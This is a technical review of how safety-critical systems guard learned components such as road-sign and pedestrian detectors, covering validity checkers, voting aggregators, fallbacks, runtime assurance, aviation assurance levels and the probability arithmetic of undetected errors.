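# Validity checkers and output aggregators: building learned components into safety-critical systems

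## How a learned component is connected to the rest of a system

A learned component is one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers use learned components for tasks that nobody knows how to specify exactly, such as finding road signs in a camera image, recognising a runway during a landing or recommending a drug dose. These components can perform very well on average, but they sometimes give wrong outputs, and developers cannot list in advance every input that will cause one. A wrong output in a car or a hospital can injure someone, so the designers of a safety-critical system (one whose failure could cause serious harm) have to build the rest of the system so that an occasional wrong output does no damage.

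Engineers connect a learned component to the rest of a system mainly through a few standard parts. A validity checker determines whether the system may use a given input or output. An aggregator combines several outputs into one. A switch replaces a rejected output with one from a fallback, which may be simpler software, a fixed value or a person. Engineers already used such parts around conventional hardware and software, for instance in aircraft flight controls.

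Papers define the learned component differently. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) includes the trained model and the data pipeline that turns raw data into model inputs, and puts monitoring in a separate component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) includes the model and the hardware and software it runs on. The definition affects who is responsible for a fault. For example, a bug in the code that resizes images is a fault in the learned component under the first definition, but arguably a fault in the rest of the system under the second.

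### From the camera to the brakes

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a self-driving car that has to obey road signs. A video camera sends frames to a pre-processing step, which evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and shrinks each frame, because a single high-definition frame holds about six million numbers. The detector first draws a box around each object in the frame, then uses a classifier to label the contents of each box, such as "car" or a particular traffic sign.

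Labels and positions go into an object database, which combines them with data from other sensors, tracks each object from frame to frame and estimates where it is and where it is heading. The database has limited space, so it also merges and discards entries. A decision component uses the database to choose an action, and control electronics carry it out through the brakes, accelerator and steering.

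If the first stage misses a stop sign, the sign never reaches the database, so the decision component does not slow the car and it enters the junction at speed. The detector can also find a sign but put it in the wrong place, which may make the car stop when it shouldn't. For example, a car on a motorway passes a sign meant only for vehicles taking the exit, the database places the sign on the main carriageway, and the car stops abruptly in fast traffic. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page of an owner's manual, warns of abnormal operation where a sign stands between the main road and an exit road, or where another vehicle has a sign attached to it. The classifier can also mislabel a sign that the first stage located correctly. If it labels a 30 mph sign as 60, the car drives at twice the limit, and the opposite error makes it slow down in front of drivers who expect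 it to keep going.

Safety engineers work backwards from outcomes like these. A hazard, in the wording of the US military standard MIL-STD-882E that SEBoK's *System Safety* reproduces, is a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident; a car approaching a junction with no intention of stopping is one. A safety requirement states what a part must do to keep its contribution to a hazard acceptably small. For the missed stop sign, Paterson and colleagues start from the number of misses per 1,000 miles that society might accept, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then take into account how many stop signs the car meets in that distance, how many frames the camera delivers for each sign, and how much room the car needs to brake on a bad surface. The illustrative requirements that result are these:

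- The detector must correctly detect a stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist must be below 1% in each frame.
- The reported position must lie within 1.2 metres of the true one.

A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. If its camera runs at 30 frames a second, it captures about 170 frames in that time, and the first requirement allows the detector to miss the sign in eight or nine of them. A detector that only just met the second requirement would report a nonexistent stop sign roughly every three seconds, so it could not be connected straight to the brakes. It becomes usable because the decision component has many frames in which to establish that a sign is there.

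Whether extra frames can make up for missed detections depends on how the errors are distributed. If testers pool the frames of many signs, a detector that missed every twentieth sign in all of its frames would also score 95%, but extra frames would not help it detect those signs.

The requirements also conflict. A more sensitive detector misses fewer signs but reports more that aren't there. A car that brakes for a nonexistent sign may be hit from behind, so braking whenever a detection is uncertain is not a safe default for this system.

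### The same error in different systems

The harm a wrong output does depends on what receives it. Intelligent speed assistance, a feature of new cars in the European Union and the UK, illustrates this because the rules allow two designs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires every such system to work out the current speed limit and show it to the driver. The manufacturer must also include either a warning, for instance by sound or vibration, when the driver exceeds the limit, or a control function that tries to hold the car's speed at or below it. If the system misreads 60 as 30, a car with the warning function gives the driver a needless warning, while a car with the control function starts to slow down. The regulation leaves responsibility with the driver, who can switch the system off.

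Errors of this sort are common. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports road tests of three cars by the British organisation Thatcham Research. The best car got about one in ten changes of speed limit wrong and the worst about one in four. EU regulators measure the share of distance driven with the correct limit, and on that measure the same two cars scored 98% and 91%. Such an average can hide errors that cluster where the limit changes. All three cars also displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5 and 100 mph. Such a reading on the dashboard reduces the driver's trust. If the car also passes it to adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed automatically, it can cause harsh braking or acceleration.

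A model's accuracy therefore cannot establish that the model is safe. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of ways to produce evidence about machine learning, points out that the same model can be fit for its purpose in one system and unfit in another.

### Detecting a wrong output and replacing it

Ashmore and colleagues considered it unreasonable to expect learned models to match the reliability of traditional components, and concluded that the wider system has to tolerate the occasional wrong output. To do this, the system must detect that an output is wrong and replace it with a value that lets the rest of the system carry on.

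Their survey described the monitor, the aggregator and the switch as ways of doing this. In 2020 Picardi, Paterson and colleagues took up the scheme in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They named "validity checkers or aggregators" as examples and left the details of deployment to further research. Other authors call a validity checker a monitor, a supervisor or a guard. The paper is about assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system has some property. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case.

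In the road-sign example, a validity checker could hold a list of the speed limits that exist in the country and reject any other reading. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, recommends this filter, and it would have stopped the 100 mph readings. It would not catch a 30 misread as a 60, since both are on the list. The checker needs another source of information, such as a map, to catch that error. A missed stop sign is even harder to catch, because the detector has produced no output for the checker to reject.

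A checker can be judged by its coverage, which is the share of the learned component's wrong outputs that it rejects, and by how often it raises false alarms by rejecting correct outputs. Making the checker stricter usually increases coverage but also causes more false alarms. Ashmore and colleagues listed as an open problem how to define a checker that protects safety without restricting the model so much that it is no longer worth having. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), similarly states that a system is of little use if it spends most of its time stopped in a safe state.

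An aggregator in the car could accept a stop sign only if it appears in most of the recent frames. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example with pedestrians. Their detector cannot reach the required 80% accuracy on every frame, so the system uses the majority result from a series of frames. In another of their examples, the system ignores a pedestrian's disappearance if it lasts only a few frames, because people do not vanish.

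An aggregator can also combine several models that look at the same frame. Ashmore and colleagues compare this with n-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program do the same job and the system compares their results. Machine-learning engineers often combine models to improve average performance, but here the purpose is to protect the system when a single model fails. This protection depends on the models failing independently, and Ashmore and colleagues doubted how independent models can be when developers train them on similar data. If all the models misread the same dirty sign, a common-mode failure, the aggregator passes the error on to the rest of the system.

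Sources of different kinds should be less prone to fail together. The European Commission regards the combination of camera, satellite positioning and up-to-date digital maps as the state of the art for speed assistance. The system still needs a rule for when these sources disagree, and the Commission's principle is that a numerical sign actually present on the road takes precedence over any other information in the car. This makes sense at roadworks, where the map is out of date, but a system that applies the principle mechanically will use the wrong source when the camera has misread the sign.

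When a checker rejects an output, the switch selects a fallback. In the road-sign example, it could discard the 100 mph reading and pass on the last limit that the checker accepted. Ashmore and colleagues list this "last-good" value as one possible fallback, along with a fixed safe value and traditionally developed and verified software, which in the car might look up the limit on a map. The last-good value can be out of date, though. If the rejected reading came from a sign that lowered the limit from 60 to 30, the switch would still pass on 60.

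In its guide, Dstl suggests that a default value may only need to be adequate until the system reaches a stationary safe state. Dstl also notes that a stationary vehicle is safe in a parking space but may be in danger in the middle lane of a motorway. Designers therefore need to consider context as carefully for a fallback as for the component it replaces.

### Where checks can sit

A checker need not wait for the output. Ashmore and colleagues name four places to monitor, and Picardi and colleagues repeat them:

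- Inputs: the system checks whether the image is within acceptable bounds before the detector receives it. Mud on the lens is a simple case, and the European Commission requires a warning when a speed assistance system detects that something is obscuring its sensor.
- Environment: the system checks whether the conditions match those that its designers assumed. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car whose pedestrian detector is meant for daylight measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it drops too far.
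- Model internals: the system looks for signs of trouble inside the detector, such as a hardware upset that has altered a value in a chip.
- Outputs: the system examines the detector's result, as the list of legal speed limits does.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort checks into three groups by the kind of problem they look for. The first group tests whether the system is still inside its operational domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. For the road-sign detector, fog thicker than the specification allows would be outside that domain. The second looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on, such as an unfamiliar design of sign on a clear day. The third uses the model's internal states or outputs to try to predict whether it will fail on a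 given input, such as an ordinary-looking stop sign that it gets wrong.

The distinction matters in practice because an unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error. Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, note that a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones. A checker that is excellent at spotting strange images may therefore miss many actual errors and raise false alarms on images the detector would have handled well.

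Ashmore and colleagues allow a person to serve as the monitor or as the fallback, as when an autonomous vehicle returns control to its driver. In medicine, the checker is often a clinician who sees the model's diagnosis and can overrule it. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers who rely on such a person to account for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

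Drivers also need enough time to take over. Daylight fades slowly enough for an orderly handover, but a driver travelling at 50 km/h who learns of a missed stop sign 80 metres ahead has less than six seconds to understand the situation and stop. Dstl calls it unfair and unsafe to expect people to react instantly in a confusing situation.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on whether these parts work comes from engineering analysis, probability theory and experiments. Engineering analysis can establish what an arrangement needs in order to work at all, such as a usable fallback and a switch that reaches it in time. Probability theory can limit how much benefit to expect from a checker or a vote, given assumptions about how often the parts fail together. Experiments test those assumptions by measuring coverage and false alarms on chosen data, or by counting how often separately trained models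 err on the same input.

A checker with high coverage may still prevent few accidents if the errors it catches were mostly harmless. Only trials of complete systems, in simulation or on real machines, can show whether harm goes down. Accident investigations and service records cover situations that no designer thought to test, but they seldom show how many wrong outputs a checker stopped unnoticed. Safety cases and studies of practitioners show what engineers can justify to a regulator and which of these arrangements they build.

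## Engineering analysis: what each pattern requires in order to work

An architectural pattern is a reusable arrangement of parts. Every pattern rests on assumptions, and analysis can uncover many of them before anyone builds or measures anything. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) analyses patterns for aircraft in this way. It takes patterns that aviation already uses for conventional software, adds four that researchers had proposed for machine learning, and examines what each one requires when its central function is a neural network.

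Aviation engineers distinguish loss of function, where a part produces no output, from erroneous function, where it produces a wrong one. Loss of function is usually easier to detect. Engineers also assign each function an assurance level from A to E, based on how severe its failure would be. Level A, for the most severe failures, requires the most rigorous development process and the most evidence. The permitted failure rate is a separate requirement.

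### Single channels, checkers and backups

In a single channel, sensor data enters the learned component and the output goes straight to whatever uses it, as when a network converts camera images directly into steering commands. The pattern has no protection against failure, so the learned component has to meet every safety requirement by itself, including the limit on failures per operating hour. Fenn and colleagues knew of no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate, or to demonstrate that its development had reached a given assurance level. They note that a 2020 report from the European aviation regulator's AI task force and the company Daedalean claimed to determine failure rates but did not make the details of the method public. They expect a single channel to be acceptable only where the safety requirements are minimal.

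The active-monitor pattern places a checker beside the learned component. The checker uses the same inputs to determine whether the output will be valid. If not, it disconnects the output or marks it as invalid for downstream components. This protects against wrong values and wrong timing, provided the system can operate for a while without output. The checker's designers must also know enough about how the outputs depend on the inputs to say where the outputs become unreliable. For a conventional function, a permitted range for each input may be enough. But a neural network may perform badly in parts of its operational domain that simple ranges can't describe, such as signs at certain angles against a low sun. The checker then has to be more complicated, which makes it harder to verify.

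The backup pattern protects against loss of function with a second, parallel function that takes over when the primary one stops. For this to work, the primary has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. But a network that mislabels a stop sign still produces output as usual and detects no fault. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that perception software can diagnose such errors, even with its conventional pre- and post-processing included. Designers also have to decide whether the backup should match the primary or only provide a reduced "limp home" capability, depending on how often the backup will be in control.

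Backups are easier to use when the failure is visible from outside the model. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) deals with failures such as downtime in the main model or a fault in one group of its input features. For a feature fault, the fallback is a second model that does not use those features, so the fault cannot degrade its predictions. This does not help when the main model receives good data and still gives a wrong answer.

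Because a learned component is poor at diagnosing itself, Fenn and colleagues also examine a combination of the two patterns. An external checker makes the decision, and a switch passes on either the learned component's output or the backup's. The combination addresses wrong outputs and keeps the function available, but it depends heavily on the checker, which designers can connect in several ways:

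- A checker on the inputs needs the same knowledge as in the active-monitor pattern: which inputs lead to bad outputs.
- A checker on the outputs doesn't need that knowledge, but it needs a definition of a safe output, which is hard to write without reference to the inputs. Steering ten degrees to the left is safe in a left-hand bend and dangerous on a straight bridge. If the learned component is faster than conventional software, its outputs may also arrive before the checker expects them.
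- A checker with its own sensor can look for conditions that degrade the learned component, such as poor light. It covers only the conditions that the developers have identified.

The switch to the backup must also be well timed. Developers usually introduce a learned component because it improves on existing software, so the backup's outputs will differ somewhat from the primary's, and a badly timed switch could itself be hazardous. The right moment to switch depends on where the learned component performs poorly, which its developers discover while building it, in a less rigorous process than the checker requires.

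### Runtime assurance and its ancestor, Simplex

Runtime assurance is the general form of this combination. Assured checkers receive trusted inputs and examine the learned component's inputs, outputs or execution. When they detect a condition that could violate safety, a switch transfers control to one or more assured fallbacks. The checkers, switch and fallbacks form a wrapper around the learned component.

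The idea comes from the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, traces Simplex to a 2001 article by Sha. In Simplex, an unverified high-performance controller runs the system until the system approaches the boundary of its safe envelope, and then a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller. The module must switch while the simpler controller can still keep the system safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still bases its runtime assurance on Simplex, because completely verifying realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

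The envelope enforces only the constraints its designers include. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and the availability of a fallback manoeuvre. A command can pass all these checks and still leave the vehicle unable to reach its remaining checkpoints.

Much of the appeal of runtime assurance is that the safety argument concerns the wrapper, so developers can retrain or replace the learned component without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this holds. The learned component must have no route to the actuators that bypasses the checker. The fallback must work from every state in which it might have to take over. The checker must also certify a whole set of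 actions, with a known probability that the set contains an unsafe one, instead of testing proposals one at a time.

Certifying a set matters because many planners try again after a rejection. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, its errors are independent, and the planner keeps submitting unsafe proposals until one passes. The chance that one passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and within fifty attempts it is about 92%. A checker that looks adequate when tested on single proposals can therefore fail in ordinary use, even if no one attacks the system.

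### Dividing the assurance levels

Runtime assurance can also save effort. Suppose the overall function requires level A. Current aviation practice can allow engineers to develop the checker, switch and fallback to level A and the complex function inside them only to level C. This is worthwhile if the wrapper is much simpler than the function. (For a conventional backup pattern, the aviation guidelines allow the primary to be at level A and the backup at level C. With a learned primary, Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing the two.)

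For a learned component inside a level A wrapper, the division has three conditions:

- Developers must assure the learned component to at least level C, and the design can take credit for the reduction only once. If an outer guard has already justified a lower level for the subsystem, an inner guard cannot lower it again.
- The checker must correctly detect all failure conditions of the learned component, under all operating conditions.
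- No failure of the learned component may cause the checker to fail.

Fenn and colleagues think engineers could protect the checker from the learned component's failures by isolating the two. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes one way to do this, using a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. The hypervisor runs the learned components in one domain and the safety-critical functions in another, better protected one.

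They doubt the other two conditions can be met. Level C is a modest grade for conventional software, but it still requires an accepted development process. In 2023 a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE was writing a standard to define such a process for machine learning. *GURU*, from November 2026, describes that standard as still in development.

Detecting every failure is harder still. Read literally, this condition would exclude even a checker with 99% coverage. Many detectors of out-of-distribution inputs are themselves learned. A checker that tests whether the system is inside its operational domain needs a complete definition of that domain, which is difficult to write for a camera on a public road. Checkers for errors on familiar-looking inputs are also hard to specify, because developers don't anticipate those errors.

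Under aviation rules, a guard reduces the assurance the learned component needs but does not eliminate it. A developer who cannot show anything about how a network came to behave as it does cannot claim level C, however good the guard is.

### Why the position of pre-processing matters

Engineers also have to decide what lies inside the wrapper. A checker that uses pre-processed data depends on the pre-processing code, though sharing the data may seem efficient because that code often checks ranges and handles missing values, much as the checker does. For example, if a bug in level C pre-processing code crops the left edge of every frame, a pedestrian there disappears from both the detector's input and the level A checker's input. If the checker shares the data, developers have to either raise everything inside the boundary to level A and lose the saving, or accept a checker that is no better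 assured than the function it checks, which defeats the purpose of the pattern.

Engineers could instead draw the boundary around the trained model alone. The pre- and post-processing code then lies outside it, and any of that code the checker depends on needs level A. Fenn and colleagues also describe a compromise, in which a separate level A function performs the operations the checker relies on, while routine work such as normalising the data stays inside the boundary at level C. The checker and the learned component then use different versions of the data, so engineers have to make sure both versions refer to the same moment.

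### Changing an output instead of rejecting it

In value overriding, the learned component passes on an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a conventional part replaces the estimate with a safe value. Groß and others proposed this in 2022 for self-driving cars, where the estimate might be the friction between the tyres and the road. When the estimate is too uncertain, the car plans its braking as though the road were slippery.

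The pattern needs a worst-case value that engineers can establish independently. Friction has one, but a steering angle does not, because no angle is safe on every stretch of road. The pattern also needs a trustworthy uncertainty measure, but networks sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence, particularly on unfamiliar inputs. Better calibration, which brings a model's stated confidence closer to how often it is right, only partly solves this. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) notes that calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities the model represents.

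An adaptive version tolerates more uncertainty when the situation carries less risk, so the car can be less cautious on an empty road than in traffic. Fenn and colleagues object that judging the risk would itself be a perception task. They also think accepting more uncertainty in this way conflicts with airworthiness rules, which require safety margins because some adverse conditions are unforeseeable. Across all air traffic, many small reductions in margin can add up unnoticed until operations are far riskier than the approved baseline.

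Function modification changes every output by an amount that engineers have proved sufficient under a stated assumption. Fenn and colleagues give the example of the boxes that an object detector draws. If a box covers only part of a car, the planner may treat the rest of the car as empty road. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, therefore counted a pedestrian detection as safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. They added a step after the detector that enlarges each predicted box, without retraining the detector.

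Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculated how much enlargement is enough. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car spans pixels 0 to 100 horizontally, and the detector draws a box of the right height that spans only 0 to 50. The shared area is half of the total, so the IoU is 0.5. Enlargement keeps the box centred at pixel 25. To reach pixel 100, the box must extend 75 pixels on each side instead of 25, so the enlargement factor is 3. The new box runs from −50 to 100.

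This example is the worst case for that IoU. If the IoU is at least α, the shared region makes up at least a fraction α of the true box's area, so the true box can be at most 1/α times as wide or as tall as the shared region. The greatest enlargement is necessary when the whole shortfall lies on one side. This gives the factor

k = (2 − α) / α

For α = 0.5, k = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3. The predicted box contains the shared region, so enlarging the predicted box by the same factor also covers the object. Schuster and colleagues proved that no smaller factor works in every case.

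The guarantee uses up a lot of space. The method enlarges the height as well as the width, so the final box in the example has four and a half times the area of the car. Schuster and colleagues compared the proved factor with the enlargement in width that cars needed in a small set of images from a driving simulator:

| Minimum IoU | Proved factor | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
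|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.00 | 4.40 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 5.67 | 2.36 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

The proved factor is close to the largest one measured when the detector is accurate, but with a poor detector it is so large that the planner might treat much of the road as occupied. A planner that already keeps a buffer around every object can use a smaller factor, though the reduction is slight for large objects. With a buffer of 50 cm on each side and a minimum IoU of 0.5, the factor for the widest possible view of a car falls only from 3 to 2.87.

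If the detector misses the car, there is no box to enlarge. The enlargement factor grows without limit as the IoU approaches zero, and is undefined at zero. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work. The system also cannot check whether the IoU meets the minimum while driving, because calculating it requires the true box, which exists only for labelled images. The proof covers only the geometry, so developers still need evidence that the detector will stay above the minimum on images it has never processed. Fenn and colleagues conclude that the pattern needs to be combined with others, such as a second detection channel with different sensors.

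### Sending difficult inputs elsewhere

Input partitioning and selection divides the possible inputs between two or more channels, at least one of which contains no machine learning. A selector sends each input to the channel responsible for it. The pattern addresses errors on inputs where developers already know the learned component performs poorly.

Fenn and colleagues discuss a design for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Several neural networks produce most of the manoeuvre advice, and a lookup table takes over where the networks are unreliable. A selector must route every input correctly to the networks or the table, and the networks must agree with the table wherever they are used. The developers established that agreement through formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about the networks' behaviour. This is possible partly because the table defines the right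 answer, whereas a camera-based detector has no such table.

The pattern also requires a fallback that is correct across the whole function. A system with such a fallback could work without the networks, but in this case they use less memory and power than the full table. Fenn and colleagues therefore regard the design as in effect a single channel that mainly improves efficiency. Each channel is the only source of advice for its own region, so the networks get no reduction in assurance level.

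### Does a checker of perception need perception?

The most serious objection to these patterns is circularity, because a checker may need to perceive the same things as the perception system it is judging. Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, separate perception from action to show where the problem arises. Perception builds a model of the surroundings, like the object database in the road-sign example, and action uses that model to choose a manoeuvre. Conventional software can check whether the manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian in the model, but the check will pass if perception has missed the pedestrian.

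Checking the world model itself is harder. A checker that builds its own model with conventional software will probably be less accurate than the learned component and raise false alarms. If it were accurate enough, the designers could use it instead of the learned component. A checker that uses machine learning also needs assurance, and will probably be less developed and tested than the main system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends keeping machine learning out of guards, since it might make their behaviour unverifiable. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) accepts that a guard may have to use it anyway, because perception without AI is so difficult.

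Wan and colleagues proved a limit that holds whatever technology the checker uses. It concerns any two situations that call for different decisions, such as a clear road and a road with a pedestrian on it. The quantity δ measures how much the checker's data differ between the two, from 0 if the data are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. If the checker lets the car continue in at most a fraction α of cases with a pedestrian, it can let the car continue in at most a fraction α + δ of cases with a clear road. For example, if α is 1% and δ is 10%, the checker stops the car on at least 89% of clear roads. A checker therefore needs information that separates the two situations, but that information need not come from a learned component.

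A different kind of sensor can sometimes provide an independent check on a learned component. Serban's *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* gives the example of a drone whose vision system reports a bird at an altitude where birds do not fly. An altimeter is enough to reject the report. Similarly, a radar can trigger emergency braking when something is close ahead, without classifying the object. These checkers avoid the circularity of needing to solve the learned component's problem in order to check its answer, because they solve an easier problem. For the same reason, they miss many errors. The altimeter cannot help reject a false report of a bird at low altitude, and the radar cannot read a stop sign.

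Jha and colleagues support using independent sensors for last-second protection and for confirming that the system is inside its operational domain. They warn that a separate guard can do harm because it has no access to the main system's plan. If a car moves over to give a cyclist more room, a lane-keeping guard could steer it back towards the cyclist.

For the rest of perception they propose model-centred assurance, in which the checker uses the same sensors as the main system, or even the same world model. The system uses its current world model to predict what each sensor will report next, and compares the prediction with the actual report. A small prediction error suggests that the model is accurate, while a large one, which they call a surprise, means that a sensor or its software has produced a wrong result or that something unexpected has happened on the road. For example, a car may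 be following a van with a bicycle painted on its rear doors along a motorway where bicycles are not allowed. As the car gets closer, the detector changes the van's label to bicycle. The world model had predicted a van, so the change counts as a surprise, and a slower reasoning process can keep the original label because of the ban on bicycles.

This method uses what the system has already established about the scene, which a frame-by-frame checker ignores. It can even react to an object that the detector fails to recognise. If an overturned lorry hides cars that were visible a moment ago, their disappearance produces a prediction error. But predictions cannot expose an error that affects the world model and the sensor reports in the same way. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that never detects red cars. Neither its world model nor its predictions include red cars, and its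 detectors report none, so the prediction errors stay small until a collision.

The proposal is to look for persistent perception errors before deployment by driving a few million miles in simulation and comparing the system's world model with the simulated world. This is easier than testing for every rare error, because a persistent error shows up repeatedly. But it still depends on the simulator containing the kind of object that the system fails to detect and rendering it as real cameras would record it. The proposal therefore reduces the circularity without removing it. Developers no longer have to check every output by other means, but they do have to show that perception has no persistent gaps.

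In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building several layers of guards. The bottom layer is a simple emergency system, such as radar-based automatic braking, that engineers can assure by traditional methods. It works within a very narrow operational domain, for instance forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Its interventions are harsh and sometimes unnecessary, so they add a safety system between it and the main system. This middle layer uses machine learning to build its own, simpler world model.

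In their example, the main system classifies an object on the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. With only the emergency system, the car would brake hard at the last moment. The middle layer detects an unidentified and possibly dangerous obstruction earlier and makes the car change lanes. Because the emergency system is responsible for guaranteeing safety, the middle layer only has to reduce how often that system intervenes. For a learned component, this is a much easier claim to support than a guarantee of safety.

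The safety argument then depends on the bottom layer, so it covers only hazards that simple sensors can detect. A car that misses a stop sign may detect nothing in front of it until it is in the junction. Bloomfield and Rushby would add emergency systems for other narrow domains, such as city traffic, and a selector to turn off the ones that do not suit the current situation. The selector would probably need machine learning to recognise the situation. They think its task is simple enough to assure directly, but an error could turn off the emergency system that the car needs.

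This exception matters because Bloomfield and Rushby otherwise try to avoid relying on learned components. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) they contrast two approaches. Under the dependability perspective, developers assume that nobody can strongly assure the learned component, and minimise the system's trust in it. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they try to assure the component itself through better training, testing and analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability, but describe a spectrum between the two and see value in combining them. The aviation rules already combine them, since even a well-guarded learned component has to reach level C. For perception, a combination looks hard to avoid because all but the crude guards require some trust in machine learning.

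### Pattern catalogues and the need for measurement

Fenn and colleagues ended their paper by recommending a catalogue of patterns for systems that contain untrusted technology, with a method for assessing each pattern and a reusable assurance argument to go with it. Some of these researchers sat on the SAE and EUROCAE committee. In slides for a talk on the paper, Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) explained that the format of a standard left no room for instructional material on architecture.

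Parts of such a catalogue now exist. *SafeDSE* (2026) lists patterns in which a checker examines the output of a "doer", and others that use two checkers, three versions or four channels. It states which faults each pattern covers, and separates random hardware faults from systematic faults, which come from the design. A learned component's errors are systematic, because identical copies of a network make the same error on the same image. Running three copies therefore protects against a failed chip but not against a misread sign. *GURU* cites a similar finding from nuclear power, where the main concern is software faults common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

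There is no complete catalogue of patterns for learned components yet. The research directions in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) include verified patterns for connecting components, each with a statement of what engineers must prove to use it.

Even a complete catalogue would omit the numbers a designer needs. Analysis can show that a checker has to detect the learned component's failures, but not whether a particular checker detects 60% or 99% of them. It can show that two guards should be different, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is hard to show that diversity helps in a given system, or to estimate by how much. Jha and colleagues presented their architecture without a case study, and proposed inserting faults in simulation to test whether surprises occur when they should.

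Engineers also have to measure how much false alarms reduce a system's availability. Dario and colleagues tried checkers on a vision-based landing system and concluded that, with current checkers, such a system would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

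## Probability theory: how much a checker or a vote can reduce risk

A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, but its errors can still be described with probabilities because nobody knows which images it will receive. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make this argument for conventional software in *Modelling software design diversity*, and it also applies to networks. A program's failure probability is the combined probability of all the inputs it handles wrongly. It therefore depends on where the program is used, so a sign detector that errs in 1% of frames on one car's routes may err more often on another's.

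Engineers usually take the permitted probability of a catastrophic failure in an airliner's flight controls to be one in a billion per hour. Testing can't directly confirm such a low figure in any reasonable time. An alternative is to measure a component and its checker separately and multiply the results, and much of the theory is about when this is valid.

### Undetected errors and rejections

Suppose a detector is wrong in a fraction e of frames. Its checker has coverage c and raises a false alarm on a fraction a of the correct frames. Then

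undetected error rate = e × (1 − c)

rejection rate = e × c + (1 − e) × a

Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, to a detector with a 1% error rate, and a checker has 95% coverage and a 2% false-alarm rate. The detector gets 360 frames an hour wrong, of which the checker rejects 342 and misses 18. The checker also rejects 2% of the 35,640 correct frames, or about 713. That makes about 1,055 rejections an hour, or one every 3.4 seconds. About two thirds of them are false alarms, despite the low false-alarm rate, because correct frames outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

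A stricter checker with 99% coverage and a 10% false-alarm rate would miss only about four errors an hour, but it would reject about 3,920 frames an hour, more than one a second.

Many wrong frames do no harm, because the error doesn't affect what the car should do or because the next frame corrects it. Timing also matters. If the 18 undetected errors are scattered over an hour, they may have no effect, but 18 in a row last 1.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres. The error rate is the same in both cases, so the error rate alone does not determine the accident rate.

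The fallback takes over every frame the checker rejects. If it is wrong in a fraction f of those frames, the system produces about 18 + 1,055 × f wrong outputs an hour. With f at 5%, the total is 71, and the fallback causes 53 of them. If f exceeds about 32%, the guarded system produces more wrong outputs than the detector would on its own. This break-even point equals the share of rejections that were justified, 342 out of 1,055, so a checker that raises many false alarms needs a better fallback. Engineers also have to measure f on the rejected frames, which are probably harder than average. A driver cannot serve as the fallback, whatever the value of f, because nobody can take over every 3.4 seconds.

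### Voting over several frames

Hawkins and colleagues did not calculate how much the majority vote helps their 80% accurate pedestrian detector. If the vote covers five frames and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

If the detector's errors are independent across the five frames, a majority vote cuts the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If the detector always gets either all five frames right or all five wrong, the error rate stays at 20%.

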